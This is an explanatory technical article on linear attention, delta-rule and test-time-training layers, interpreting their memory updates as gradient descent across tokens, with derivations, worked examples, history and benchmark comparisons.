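# Gradient descent across tokens and across layers in linear attention and test-time-training networks

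## Layers, token positions and the memory of linear attention

Linear attention is a type of layer in neural networks that process sequences, such as language models. Like the related delta-rule and test-time-training layers, it keeps a small, fixed-size memory and updates it at every token (a word or piece of a word). The update formula is often the same as one step of gradient descent, the procedure for training neural networks. Researchers therefore describe such a network as "learning" while it processes text, even though its ordinary training has ended.

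Learning of this sort proceeds in steps, which could be either the tokens or the layers, because a network computes both along the tokens of its input and up through its stack of layers. In the reading across positions, successive tokens are the steps of an optimizer (a procedure that lowers an error by repeated corrections) acting on the memory. In the reading across depth, successive layers are the steps, and they act on a model that exists only implicitly in the activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer. A more deflationary position is that the algebra is correct, but the word "training" adds little when "linear attention" already describes the computation.

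### The residual stream

A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through its layers in order. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes a second vector and adds it to the first:

x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + (output of layer ℓ)

The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. The notes *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) give this rule for the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, following a 2021 article by Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues. A transformer alternates feed-forward blocks, which transform the vector at each position separately, with attention layers, which move information between positions. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that no other part of a transformer moves information between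 positions. Anything the vector at one token reflects about earlier tokens has therefore come through attention.

### Keys, values, queries and the causal mask

From the vector x_t of token t, an attention layer computes three more, using three matrices that do not change while the model reads:

k_t = W_K x_t,  v_t = W_V x_t,  q_t = W_Q x_t

These are the key, the value and the query. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes attention as a soft dictionary lookup, and the three names fit that picture: the key is an address, the value is the content at that address, and the query is the address a token wants to look up. The lookup is soft because no query needs to match a key exactly. The layer scores every key against the query and returns a mixture of all the values, with more weight on the better matches. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the work that introduced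 the transformer, the weights come from a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total:

o_t = Σ_{j≤t} a_{tj} v_j,  with a_{tj} = exp(k_jᵀq_t / √d) / Σ_{i≤t} exp(k_iᵀq_t / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of keys and queries have a variance of about one, their dot product has a variance of about d. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that large scores early in training would push nearly all the weight onto a single token and leave the gradients badly scaled. Practical models run several of these lookups, called heads, in parallel in each layer, each with its own keys, values and queries.

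The sums stop at j = t because of the causal mask, which lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens. A language model is trained to predict the next token, and without the mask it could read that token directly from the input. The mask also gives the sequence a direction. Without it, there would be no obvious sense in which one token came before another as a step in a procedure.

### Linear attention in two equal forms

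Two deletions turn softmax attention into linear attention. Without the exponential (and the scaling inside it), the weight of token j is the plain dot product k_jᵀq_t. Without the division by the total, the weights no longer have to sum to one. What remains is

o_t = Σ_{j≤t} v_j (k_jᵀ q_t)

Matrix multiplication is associative, so the brackets can move: v_j (k_jᵀ q_t) equals (v_j k_jᵀ) q_t. The product v_j k_jᵀ is a matrix, with a row for each entry of the value and a column for each entry of the key. The query is now a common factor at the right of every term and comes out of the sum:

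o_t = S_t q_t,  with S_t = Σ_{j≤t} v_j k_jᵀ

The matrix S_t is the state of the layer. The sum for token t contains one more term than the sum for token t−1, which gives the recurrent form, starting from S_0 = 0:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ,  o_t = S_t q_t

For each token, the layer writes the value into a matrix under the key, then reads from the matrix with the query. It can discard the individual tokens because it reads only from the matrix.

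The exponential had stood in the way of this. To split exp(kᵀq) into a part that depends only on the key and a part that depends only on the query takes vectors of infinite length, as Katharopoulos and colleagues note. Their own layer was a halfway house. It passed keys and queries through a simple function φ that makes all entries positive, and it kept the division by the total, which requires a second running sum, z_t = z_{t−1} + φ(k_t). Later models mostly did without the division, and Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, call it unnecessary in practice. In what follows k and q stand for the key and query after any such function. (Readers who go back to Katharopoulos and colleagues will find the state transposed, with keys along the rows.)

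A small example shows how both forms work and how overlapping keys cause errors. The values here are single numbers, so the state has one row. The first token has key (1, 0) and value 2, and the second has key (0.6, 0.8) and value 5. After the first token, the state is (2, 0). The second adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which makes the state (5, 4). A query of (1, 0), identical to the first key, then returns 5. The sum form gives the same result, 2 × 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 5. But the value stored under that key was 2. The other 3 comes from the second token, because its key overlaps with the first.

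Softmax attention can reduce such leaks by scaling up the query. Multiplying the query by ten raises the scores to 10 and 6. After exponentiation and normalization (leaving out the √d), the first token gets about 98% of the weight, and the output is about 2.05. In linear attention, the same change only multiplies the output by ten, and restoring the division by the total gives 3.125 with either query. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, treat this interference between stored pairs as the central failure of the plain additive layer, one that grows as more pairs go into a matrix of fixed size.

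In exchange, linear attention needs less computation on long texts. Softmax attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so its total computation grows with the square of the text's length, and its store of keys and values keeps growing. The linear layer does the same amount of computation for each token. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences, with performance similar to ordinary transformers on the images and speech they tested. But Irie and Gershman write that the plain linear transformer performs much worse than softmax attention in practice, while Cerruti and colleagues find that newer variants, with better rules for writing to memory, have closed much of the gap.

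The recurrent form of linear attention takes one step per token, and Katharopoulos and colleagues state that their recurrence runs "with respect to time and not depth". The sum form is a weighted total that parallel hardware can compute all at once, without a sequence of steps. Both forms give the same output for the same input, so the outputs alone cannot establish that the layer computes step by step.

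### Gradient descent, in batches and online

Gradient descent adjusts a set of weights so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from what they should be. The gradient ∇L(S) lists how fast the loss L rises as each entry of S rises. One step moves every entry the other way, by an amount that the step size η controls:

S ← S − η ∇L(S)

A batch step computes the gradients for all the examples at the same S, while an online step computes the gradient for one example at the current S and updates S before the next example.

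*Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) describes Adaline, a machine on which an operator could do online steps by hand. It had sixteen toggle switches for the input pattern and seventeen adjustable weights, one for each switch and one constant. The operator set a pattern, set the desired output on another switch, and read the error off a meter. The operator then changed all seventeen weights by the same amount, each change removing a seventeenth of the error, until the meter read zero. After the operator did the same for a second pattern, the first would usually show some error again, because the second correction had disturbed the first. Removing only half the error each time halves the step size and doubles the time the machine takes to settle. Widrow and Hoff liked working one pattern at a time partly because the machine then needed no storage for past examples, since its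 weights held everything it retained from them, as the state does in linear attention.

Two losses are common in the literature for a matrix S that stores values v under keys k. The dot-product loss, −⟨v, Sk⟩, falls as the output Sk lines up better with v or grows longer in that direction. Its gradient is −v kᵀ, so a gradient step of size one adds v kᵀ to the state, which is exactly the recurrence of linear attention. Since the gradient does not depend on S, processing the pairs one at a time gives the same result as processing them all at once.

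With the squared-error loss, ½‖Sk − v‖², batch and online steps lead to different states, because the gradient, (Sk − v)kᵀ, depends on what the state already returns for the key. Take the two pairs from the example and a step size of one. A batch step from zero leads to (5, 4), the same state as linear attention. Two online steps lead to (4.28, 3.04), because after the first step the state already returns 1.2 for the second key, so the second step adds only the missing 3.8. The online version is the delta rule, S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ, where the layer computes the step size β_t, or write strength, from the token. A mesa-layer instead solves exactly for the matrix that minimizes the squared error on all the pairs so far plus a penalty on large entries, and outputs that matrix's prediction.

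Training can also be described as attention. When gradient descent trains an ordinary linear layer, the result is the starting weights plus a sum of products, each pairing an error signal with the input that caused it. That sum has the same form as S_t, so one can rewrite the trained layer as unnormalized attention over its training examples. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this to trace which training examples contribute to a given prediction in small image classifiers and a small language model. The equivalence does not make the image classifier a transformer, nor does it show that describing the classifier this way is useful.

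### Inner loss and outer training

The dot-product and squared-error losses above are inner losses, meaning they measure the error on key-value pairs that the state supposedly reduces while the model reads its input. A linear-attention layer never evaluates such a loss. It adds v_t k_tᵀ to its state, and theorists choose the loss so that this addition is a gradient step.

Outer training is ordinary training, done on a large body of text before anyone uses the model. It lowers a loss that measures the model's performance, such as the error in predicting the next token, and it sets W_K, W_V, W_Q and all the other permanent weights. Irie and Gershman call these the slow weights and the state the fast weights, because the state starts from zero with each new text and changes at every token. Outer training also determines the target of the inner loss, because the network computes the "desired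 output" v_t of each inner step using W_V, whereas Adaline's operator supplied the desired output from outside.

The state and the residual stream are both updated by addition. Each token adds a term to the state, S_t = S_{t−1} + ΔS_t, and each layer adds a term to the residual stream, x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + Δx_ℓ. A gradient step has the same form, which is why both tokens and layers have been interpreted as steps of an optimizer. The shared form alone doesn't support either interpretation, because any sequence of values can be written this way. Each interpretation is informative only if we can specify a loss whose gradient produces the updates the network actually computes.

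### Early history

Most of these parts are older than the transformer. Widrow and Hoff's 1960 procedure is the delta rule for a single output. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, stored pairs of keys and data in a matrix as the sum of their products, and recalled a datum by multiplying the matrix by its key. Recall was perfect when the keys were orthogonal (their dot products were zero). Otherwise there was crosstalk, Kohonen's term for the leak in the example above. The keys came from outside the memory. In the 1980s von der Malsburg, and later Hinton and Plaut, proposed networks that combine fast and slow weights, but by Irie and Gershman's account none of this early work had a way to learn how the fast weights should change.

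*Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992) describes a slow network that outputs changes to the weights of a fast network and is trained by gradient descent through the effects of those changes. *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991) compared two ways of producing the changes. The slow network can have one output for every fast weight, which soon becomes unwieldy, or it can have two short lists of outputs whose products give the changes. On a toy task, signalling the first event B since the last event A, the direct version learned within 300 time steps and the product version within 800. The product version survives in transformers, where its two lists are called keys and values.

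The link to attention came more than two decades later. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* credits Ba and colleagues (2016) with showing that attention without normalization is equivalent to the fast weights of the 1990s. Katharopoulos and colleagues derived the recurrent form for transformers in 2020 to improve efficiency. Schlag and colleagues set out the equivalence for linearized attention in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021). Because they treated the layer as a finite memory, they could also see that it would run out of capacity, and they replaced its additive update with the delta rule.

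## The view that each token is a training step

In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, the slow network programs the fast one, and in plain linear attention the only instruction available to it is "add v kᵀ". That instruction can't replace anything. If a text gives a person's address and later gives a new one, the state ends up holding the sum of the two. The improved instruction that Schlag and colleagues propose reads what the state already returns for the key, v_old = S_{t−1}k_t, and mixes it with the incoming value, v_new = β_t v_t + (1 − β_t) v_old. It then takes the old value out from under the key and puts the mixture in:

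S_t = S_{t−1} − v_old k_tᵀ + v_new k_tᵀ = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ

The right-hand side is Widrow and Hoff's procedure, so Schlag and colleagues also call the write strength β_t a learning rate. The network computes β_t at each token from that token's vector alone, but above the first layer the vector already carries information about the earlier text.

Later work describes the layer more directly as an optimizer. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same layer, usually called DeltaNet, as taking one online gradient step on a regression loss. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) treats nearly every sequence layer in use, including softmax attention, as solving a regression problem defined by the keys and values, and attributes the differences in quality to how well each layer solves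 it.

### Deriving the two updates

Let S_ij be the entry of the state in row i and column j. The dot-product loss for one pair, its derivative with respect to that entry, and the resulting step of size one are:

L(S) = −⟨v, Sk⟩ = −Σ_i Σ_j v_i S_ij k_j

∂L/∂S_ij = −v_i k_j, so ∇L(S) = −v kᵀ

S_t = S_{t−1} − ∇L(S_{t−1}) = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

This is the additive write of linear attention. For the squared-error loss, with step size β_t:

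L(S) = ½‖Sk − v‖² = ½ Σ_i (Σ_j S_ij k_j − v_i)²

∂L/∂S_ij = (Sk − v)_i k_j, so ∇L(S) = (Sk − v) kᵀ

S_t = S_{t−1} − β_t (S_{t−1}k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ

S_t = S_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The third line is the delta rule. The last line regroups its terms, where I is the identity matrix, so that the first term shows what the layer erases and the second shows what it writes.

The two losses lead to different results when a key-value pair repeats. Suppose the key has length one and β is one. After the pair appears once, both layers return v for that key. After it appears twice, the additive layer returns 2v, and after three times 3v, because the dot-product loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the output grows in the direction of v. The delta-rule layer returns v each time, since its error is already zero after the first update. The squared-error gradient grows with the error, while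 the dot-product gradient does not depend on it, which Yang, Wang and colleagues offer as an intuitive reason why DeltaNet retrieves stored values better.

The same update can be derived from more than one loss, though. Linear attention, as already seen, is also one batch gradient step on the squared error, starting from zero. The delta rule also has a dot-product form. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) lists it with a dot-product objective in which the corrected value β_t(v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) replaces v_t. The squared error is arguably the more natural description of the delta rule because it has a target that the state can reach, but the computation is the same under both losses.

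### How far one step corrects the error

Before the step, the error at the current key is S_{t−1}k − v. Substituting the delta rule for S_t gives the error after it:

S_t k − v = (S_{t−1}k − v) − β (S_{t−1}k − v)(kᵀk) = (1 − β‖k‖²)(S_{t−1}k − v)

For a key of length one, the step multiplies the error by 1 − β. With β = 0 the layer ignores the token, with β = 0.5 it halves the error, and with β = 1 it stores the new value exactly. Between 1 and 2 the step overshoots, so the error changes sign but still shrinks. At 2 the error is as large as before, and beyond 2 it grows. DeltaNet computes β by passing a learned number through a sigmoid, which keeps β between 0 and 1.

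That safeguard works only if the keys are not too long. A key of length 2 has ‖k‖² = 4, and with β = 1 the factor is −3, so the update triples the size of the error. Long keys can also corrupt the stored state. At every token the layer multiplies its state by I − βkkᵀ, which leaves everything orthogonal to the key unchanged and scales the component along the key by 1 − β‖k‖². If this factor is often below −1, the state can grow over thousands of tokens until the numbers overflow.

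Yang, Wang and colleagues therefore divide every key by its length. Schlag and colleagues had divided each key by the sum of its (positive) entries, which is also safe but can make the steps very small. Under that earlier normalization, a key with 64 equal entries has a squared length of 1/64, so even a write strength of one removes less than 2% of the error. In models with 340 million parameters, switching only the normalization from sum to length lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 31.1 to 28.0. Dividing by length also means that when β = 1, the layer erases exactly one direction of its memory, the one along the key, and keeps all the others.

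One can instead adapt the step to the key. A step size of 1/‖k‖² removes the whole error for a key of any length. Adaline's corrections of a seventeenth per weight were steps of this size, since seventeen inputs of plus or minus one have a squared length of 17. Longhorn, a layer that Wang and colleagues discuss, picks the state that minimizes a weighted sum of two things, the distance from the old state and the error on the new pair:

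½‖S − S_{t−1}‖² + (δ/2)‖v_t − Sk_t‖²

Setting the gradient to zero gives the delta rule with step size δ/(1 + δ‖k_t‖²). This step multiplies the error by 1/(1 + δ‖k_t‖²), which lies between 0 and 1 for any key length. For keys of length one, any write strength between 0 and 1 corresponds to some δ, so a DeltaNet step also exactly optimizes a trade-off between keeping the old memory and fitting the new pair.

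Some designers let β go up to 2 so that a step can flip the sign of what the state holds. With β = 2 and a value of zero, the step multiplies whatever the state holds under the key by −1. A layer that does this at every 1 in a string of bits, and does nothing at every 0, keeps track of whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, cites a proof by Grazzi and colleagues that linear recurrent layers of finite precision cannot do this if all such factors are positive. The flip leaves the squared error unchanged, so it is useless as a training step, and the optimizer reading does not explain what it is for.

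### Interference between two pairs

The factor 1 − β describes only the key that the layer has just written to. What happens to the other keys is clearest in an example, with the same two keys as before but new values:

k₁ = (1, 0), v₁ = 1; k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), v₂ = 2; β = 1

Both keys have length one, and their dot product is 0.6. After the first pair, the additive layer and the delta-rule layer both hold the state (1, 0), which correctly returns 1 for k₁.

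The additive layer then adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and ends at (2.2, 1.6). For k₂ this state returns 2.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.6 instead of the stored value, 2. The extra 0.6 comes from the first value, because the keys overlap. For k₁ the state returns 2.2 instead of 1.

The delta-rule layer first computes its state's output for k₂, which is 0.6, so the error relative to the target of 2 is 1.4. It then adds 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 1.12) to the state, giving (1.84, 1.12). The new state returns exactly 2 for k₂, but it returns 1.84 for k₁.

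| Answer for | Correct | Additive write | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁, the older key | 1 | 2.2 | 1.84 |
| k₂, the newer key | 2 | 2.6 | 2 |

So the delta rule protects the new pair from the old one, but not the old pair from the new one. A step at key k changes the answer at any other key k′ by

β (v − S_{t−1}k)(kᵀk′)

which here is 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. The damage vanishes only if the keys are orthogonal or the error was already zero. Keys with d entries leave room for at most d mutually orthogonal keys, as Schlag and colleagues stress, so a text with more distinct items than that must cause some interference. The delta rule still does less damage here than the additive write, since it adds only what is missing.

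The exact least-squares solution, (1, 1.75), gets both answers right. The delta rule would approach it if the layer could alternate between the two pairs. A second pass would cut the error at k₁ from 0.84 to about 0.30. Ordinary training repeats its examples partly for this reason, but a DeltaNet layer takes only one step on each token. "Training" here therefore means one pass through the text, in order, with the most recent examples fitted best.

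### Forgetting as weight decay

A layer that only corrects errors has no quick way to clear its memory. When a document changes topic, DeltaNet can overwrite old pairs one direction at a time, as new keys happen to point their way. Many newer layers therefore multiply the whole state by a number α_t between 0 and 1 at each token, a forgetting gate that the network computes from the token. Added to linear attention, the gate gives the update of Mamba-2, up to details of how the network computes its terms:

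S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

In ordinary training, weight decay means adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. With a penalty (λ/2)‖S‖², where ‖S‖² is the sum of the squared entries, the gradient gains a term λS. A step of size one on the dot-product loss then gives (1 − λ)S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ, which is the Mamba-2 update with α = 1 − λ. The same penalty on the squared error gives

S_t = (1 − β_t λ_t) S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ

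Gated DeltaNet, the layer that Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh introduced, differs in a detail of timing:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ = α_t S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − α_t S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ

Gated DeltaNet shrinks the state first and then measures the error on the shrunken state. In the two-pair example, if α = 0.5 at the second token, the state shrinks to (0.5, 0) and returns 0.3 for k₂, and a correction of 1.7 brings the answer at k₂ to exactly 2. Textbook weight decay would measure the error before shrinking, add only 1.4, and leave the answer at 1.7. Wang and colleagues show that rescaling the step size and the value turns one form into the other, so the difference is partly a matter of parameterization. But to match textbook weight decay, Gated DeltaNet would need a step size of β/α, which is 2 in this case, and a layer that uses a sigmoid to keep its step size below one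 cannot reach that value.

Forgetting also does not remove interference. In the same example, Gated DeltaNet returns 1.52 for k₁, which is closer to the correct value of 1 than DeltaNet's 1.84. But only 0.5 of the 1.52 comes from the stored value, and the other 1.02 comes from the second pair.

Kimi Delta Attention, from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, gives each entry of the key its own forgetting rate. In the notation used here, a diagonal matrix D_t of rates replaces α_t:

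S_t = S_{t−1} D_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

In optimizer terms, each column of the state has its own weight-decay penalty. Cerruti and colleagues point out that this lets the layer preserve some key dimensions while quickly clearing others, and that the layer reduces to Gated DeltaNet when the decay rates are equal.

The comparison with weight decay is algebraically exact, but their purposes are less alike. In ordinary training, weight decay is usually a small setting that the engineer chooses in advance. Here the network computes it at every token, and can set it high enough to erase the memory in one step. Even mild forgetting accumulates, so if α = 0.99 at every token, a key-value pair that no later token otherwise changes keeps less than 0.01% of its strength after 1,000 tokens.

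Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh tested for this drawback with "needle in a haystack" tasks, in which a model must recall one key-value pair hidden in a long text. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on sequences of 4,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Surrounding text and length | DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive filler, 8,000 tokens | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
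| Real essays, 4,000 tokens | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |

With repetitive filler there is little else to store, so forgetting can only hurt, and DeltaNet, which has no gate, does best. Real essays fill the memory with competing material that DeltaNet cannot clear, so it fails. Gated DeltaNet does well in both settings, though it too drops to 29.6% on essays of 8,000 tokens. The results fit the account of interference and forgetting well, but "the layer multiplies its memory by α" predicts the same pattern without calling the gate weight decay.

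### Test-time regression

Wang and colleagues start from the job that a memory has to do, which is to return v_i when given k_i. Finding a function m that does this for all the pairs so far is a regression problem:

minimize over m: ½ Σ_{i≤t} γ_i ‖v_i − m(k_i)‖²

The layer's output is then m(q_t). A designer chooses the weights γ_i, which determine how much each past pair counts; the class of functions that m comes from; and the optimizer, which finds m or an approximation to it. The main layer types differ in these three choices as follows.

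| Layer | Weight on past pairs | Function class | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Equal | Linear | One batch step from zero |
| Gated linear attention, including Mamba-2 | Falls with age | Linear | One batch step from zero |
| DeltaNet | Equal | Linear | One online step per token |
| Gated DeltaNet | Equal, with a penalty on large states | Linear | One online step per token, with weight decay |
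| Softmax attention | Higher for keys near the query | Constant around the query | Exact solution, computed anew for each query |

The exact linear solution multiplies the sum Σ v_i k_iᵀ by the inverse of Σ k_i k_iᵀ, a matrix that measures how the keys overlap. Linear attention is weak because it omits this inverse, as its entry shows, treating the keys as if they were orthogonal and of length one. In the two-pair example, including the inverse would change (2.2, 1.6) to (1, 1.75).

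In gated linear attention, the weight of a pair is the product of all the gates since it arrived. In this framework, the gate in Mamba-2 sets how much old pairs count in the regression, while the gate in Gated DeltaNet is a penalty inside the optimizer. For additive layers, the two descriptions give the same formula. DeltaNet favours recent pairs even though it weights all pairs equally, because its online optimizer keeps overwriting what it fitted earlier.

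Softmax attention fits less obviously. Suppose the layer looks for a single constant vector c that best matches the stored values, counting each pair by how close its key is to the query. The best c is the weighted average of the values:

c = Σ_i s(k_i, q) v_i / Σ_i s(k_i, q)

This has the form of softmax attention, except that softmax weights depend on the dot product kᵀq rather than on distance. If keys and queries all have length one, ‖k − q‖² = 2 − 2kᵀq, so the closeness measure exp(−‖k − q‖²/(2√d)) equals exp(kᵀq/√d) times a constant that cancels in the division. Some large transformers normalize keys and queries in a similar way because it stabilizes training, and Wang and colleagues think their derivation explains why this works. Without this normalization, the match is only approximate.

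Test-time regression is a broader claim than the view that each token is a training step, because it also covers softmax attention. A softmax layer keeps every key-value pair and solves a new regression problem for each query, so it has no state that improves token by token. Only the online rows of the table describe a learner that updates step by step through the text.

Wang and colleagues tested several layers directly as regression methods, with no trained parameters. The task was to predict a number from a 64-dimensional signal whose entries were correlated and whose dynamics changed a quarter of the way through. Linear attention did worst, as the missing factor would suggest. The exact linear solution with equal weights never recovered from the change, while softmax-style regression adapted quickly. The keys in this experiment were given, not learned. In a language model, outer training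 sets W_K and can produce keys that overlap less, so the ranking may not carry over.

Outer training and the architecture also determine what the inner regression learns to predict. If the key and value come from the same token, the state learns to map one version of that token to another, which does little to help predict what comes next. If the key instead comes from the previous token and the value from the current one, then after reading "Marie Curie" the state associates "Marie" with "Curie", and a later "Marie" retrieves "Curie". Wang and colleagues prove that a single linear-attention layer can then solve a standard recall task with no parameters except suitable token vectors. Recurrent models get such pairs from a short convolution, which blends each token with the few before it. Yang, Wang and colleagues report that adding one to a 340-million-parameter DeltaNet lowered its perplexity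 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 50.9 to 37.4. Changing how keys are normalized had lowered the same score from 56.0 to 37.6, so the choice of training pairs can evidently matter about as much as the details of the training step.

Researchers have used this framework to design new models. Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Switching Linear Attention*, replace the single linear function with a mixture of linear functions. They derive an update that corrects each component using its own prediction error, scaled by how well that component fits the new pair. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FG2-GDN*, borrow loosely from Adam and AdaGrad, optimizers that give every weight its own step size, and replace Kimi Delta Attention's single write strength with one for each key dimension. Adam and AdaGrad set step sizes from the gradients so far, while in FG2-GDN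 the network computes them from the current token. At 1.3 billion parameters, the change raised average accuracy on a set of common-sense tests from 53.2% to 54.0%, but lowered the overall score on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, from 16.4 to 16.0. The researchers trained each model only once, so differences this small may be noise.

Other designs move away from gradient steps. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) controls erasing and writing separately. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *KDA+* that Gated DeltaNet-2's way of separating them can make the state grow until training fails.

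### Delta-rule layers in current language models

For some years the delta rule was too slow to train at scale, because each correction depends on the state left by the previous token and the original algorithm processed the tokens in order. Yang, Wang and colleagues developed an algorithm that computes the corrections for a block of tokens, typically 64 or 128, with a few large matrix multiplications. The result is mathematically the same as taking the steps one at a time. They used it to train a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 16.87, nearly the same as the 16.85 of a comparable transformer.

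A model can match a transformer's perplexity without matching its recall. On six retrieval tasks built from real documents, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh measured an average accuracy of 37.0% for a transformer, 30.6% for Gated DeltaNet and 26.2% for DeltaNet. Their best hybrid, which combined Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 layers with softmax attention over the latest 2,000 tokens, reached 40.1%. The inputs were no longer than that window, so the attention layers could attend to the whole input.

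Steifer proves that, in one setting, a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention layers can do more than either kind alone. The model reads a string of bits and then a position, and must combine the bit at that position with the parity of the whole string. With numbers of fixed precision, one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can answer immediately. Attention layers alone must first write out a number of intermediate steps that grows as a power of the input length. Gated DeltaNet layers alone fail unless their state grows in proportion to the string's length, because they must compress the bits before they read the position.

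Delta-rule layers have reached widely used models in hybrid form. According to Steifer, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has 48 layers, in which runs of Gated DeltaNet alternate with softmax attention. Steifer also describes Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model in which Gated DeltaNet replaces most of the attention layers. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the later Qwen3.5 as a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer.

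The largest example so far is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls it essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear, the model that introduced Kimi Delta Attention, with 2.8 trillion parameters instead of 48 billion. That made it by far the largest model with openly available weights. The makers of the leading closed models do not publish their designs in this detail, so outsiders cannot tell how common such layers are in those models.

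## Test-time-training layers with stronger inner learners

DeltaNet uses a simple inner learner, a linear model that takes one gradient step on each token. If the layer works by learning, a better learner should make a better layer. Researchers have tried replacing the linear model with a small neural network, improving the optimizer, and solving the least-squares problem exactly instead of taking gradient steps towards its solution.

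### A neural network as the state

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, called their design a test-time-training (TTT) layer, because its state goes on training while the model is in use. The state S_t holds the weights of a small model f, and each token changes them by a gradient step on the squared error:

L_t(S) = ½‖f(k_t; S) − v_t‖²

S_t = S_{t−1} − η_t ∇L_t(S_{t−1}),  o_t = f(q_t; S_t)

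If f multiplies the key by a matrix, this update is the delta rule. TTT-Linear uses a matrix, while TTT-MLP uses a network with two layers of weights, a nonlinear function between them, and a hidden layer four times as wide as the input. In both, f also normalizes the result and adds the input back to it, so TTT-Linear differs slightly from DeltaNet.

Because the network contains a nonlinear function, it can store key-value pairs that a matrix can't. If one key is the sum of two others, a matrix must map it to the sum of their values, even if its value in the text was different.

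Outer training differentiates through the inner gradient steps, which means taking gradients of gradients. The next-token error can then adjust W_K, W_V, W_Q, the starting state S_0 and the rule that computes the step size η_t from the token. Sun and colleagues describe this as learning the inner task itself. Outer training does not directly reward a low inner loss. Even so, in the first three layers of a model with 125 million parameters, each step reduced the inner loss on the current token, and states later in the text had lower losses than the starting state. Whether trained layers depend on this reduction is disputed. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that they do not.

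### Updating in chunks

Online steps have to happen in order, which wastes most of the capacity of parallel hardware. The block algorithm for DeltaNet gets around this, but it relies on the update being linear in the state. For a neural network, Sun and colleagues instead change the computation. They divide the text into chunks of 16 tokens and take all the gradients in a chunk at the state S_c with which the chunk began:

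S_t = S_c − Σ_{i=c+1}^{t} η_i ∇L_i(S_c)

This is online gradient descent when each chunk is one token, and a single step of batch gradient descent when one chunk covers the whole text. Each token reads a state that includes its own write and the earlier writes in its chunk, but none of those writes corrects for the others.

A chunked linear layer behaves like linear attention within a chunk and corrects errors only from one chunk to the next. In the two-pair example, suppose both pairs fall in the first chunk, the state is a plain matrix that starts at zero, and the step size is one. The resulting state is (2.2, 1.6), the same as in linear attention, whereas the delta rule gives (1.84, 1.12).

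Even so, those corrections made a large difference. Sun and colleagues started from linear attention and added the parts of TTT-Linear one at a time, using models with 125 million parameters and a context length of 2,048 tokens.

| Configuration | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linear attention, as one batch step | 15.23 |
| + learned starting state | 15.27 |
| + normalization and added input inside f | 14.05 |
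| + chunks of 16 tokens | 12.35 |
| + learned step size | 11.99 |
| + surrounding block taken from Mamba | 11.09 |

Going from one chunk to 128 brought the largest improvement. This is good evidence that successive steps matter, because the model and the loss stayed the same and only the states at which the layer took its gradients changed. Even smaller chunks lowered perplexity further but ran more slowly. The last row changes the components around the inner learner, using those that the recurrent model Mamba places around its memory layer, including a short convolution. This helped more than learning the step size did.

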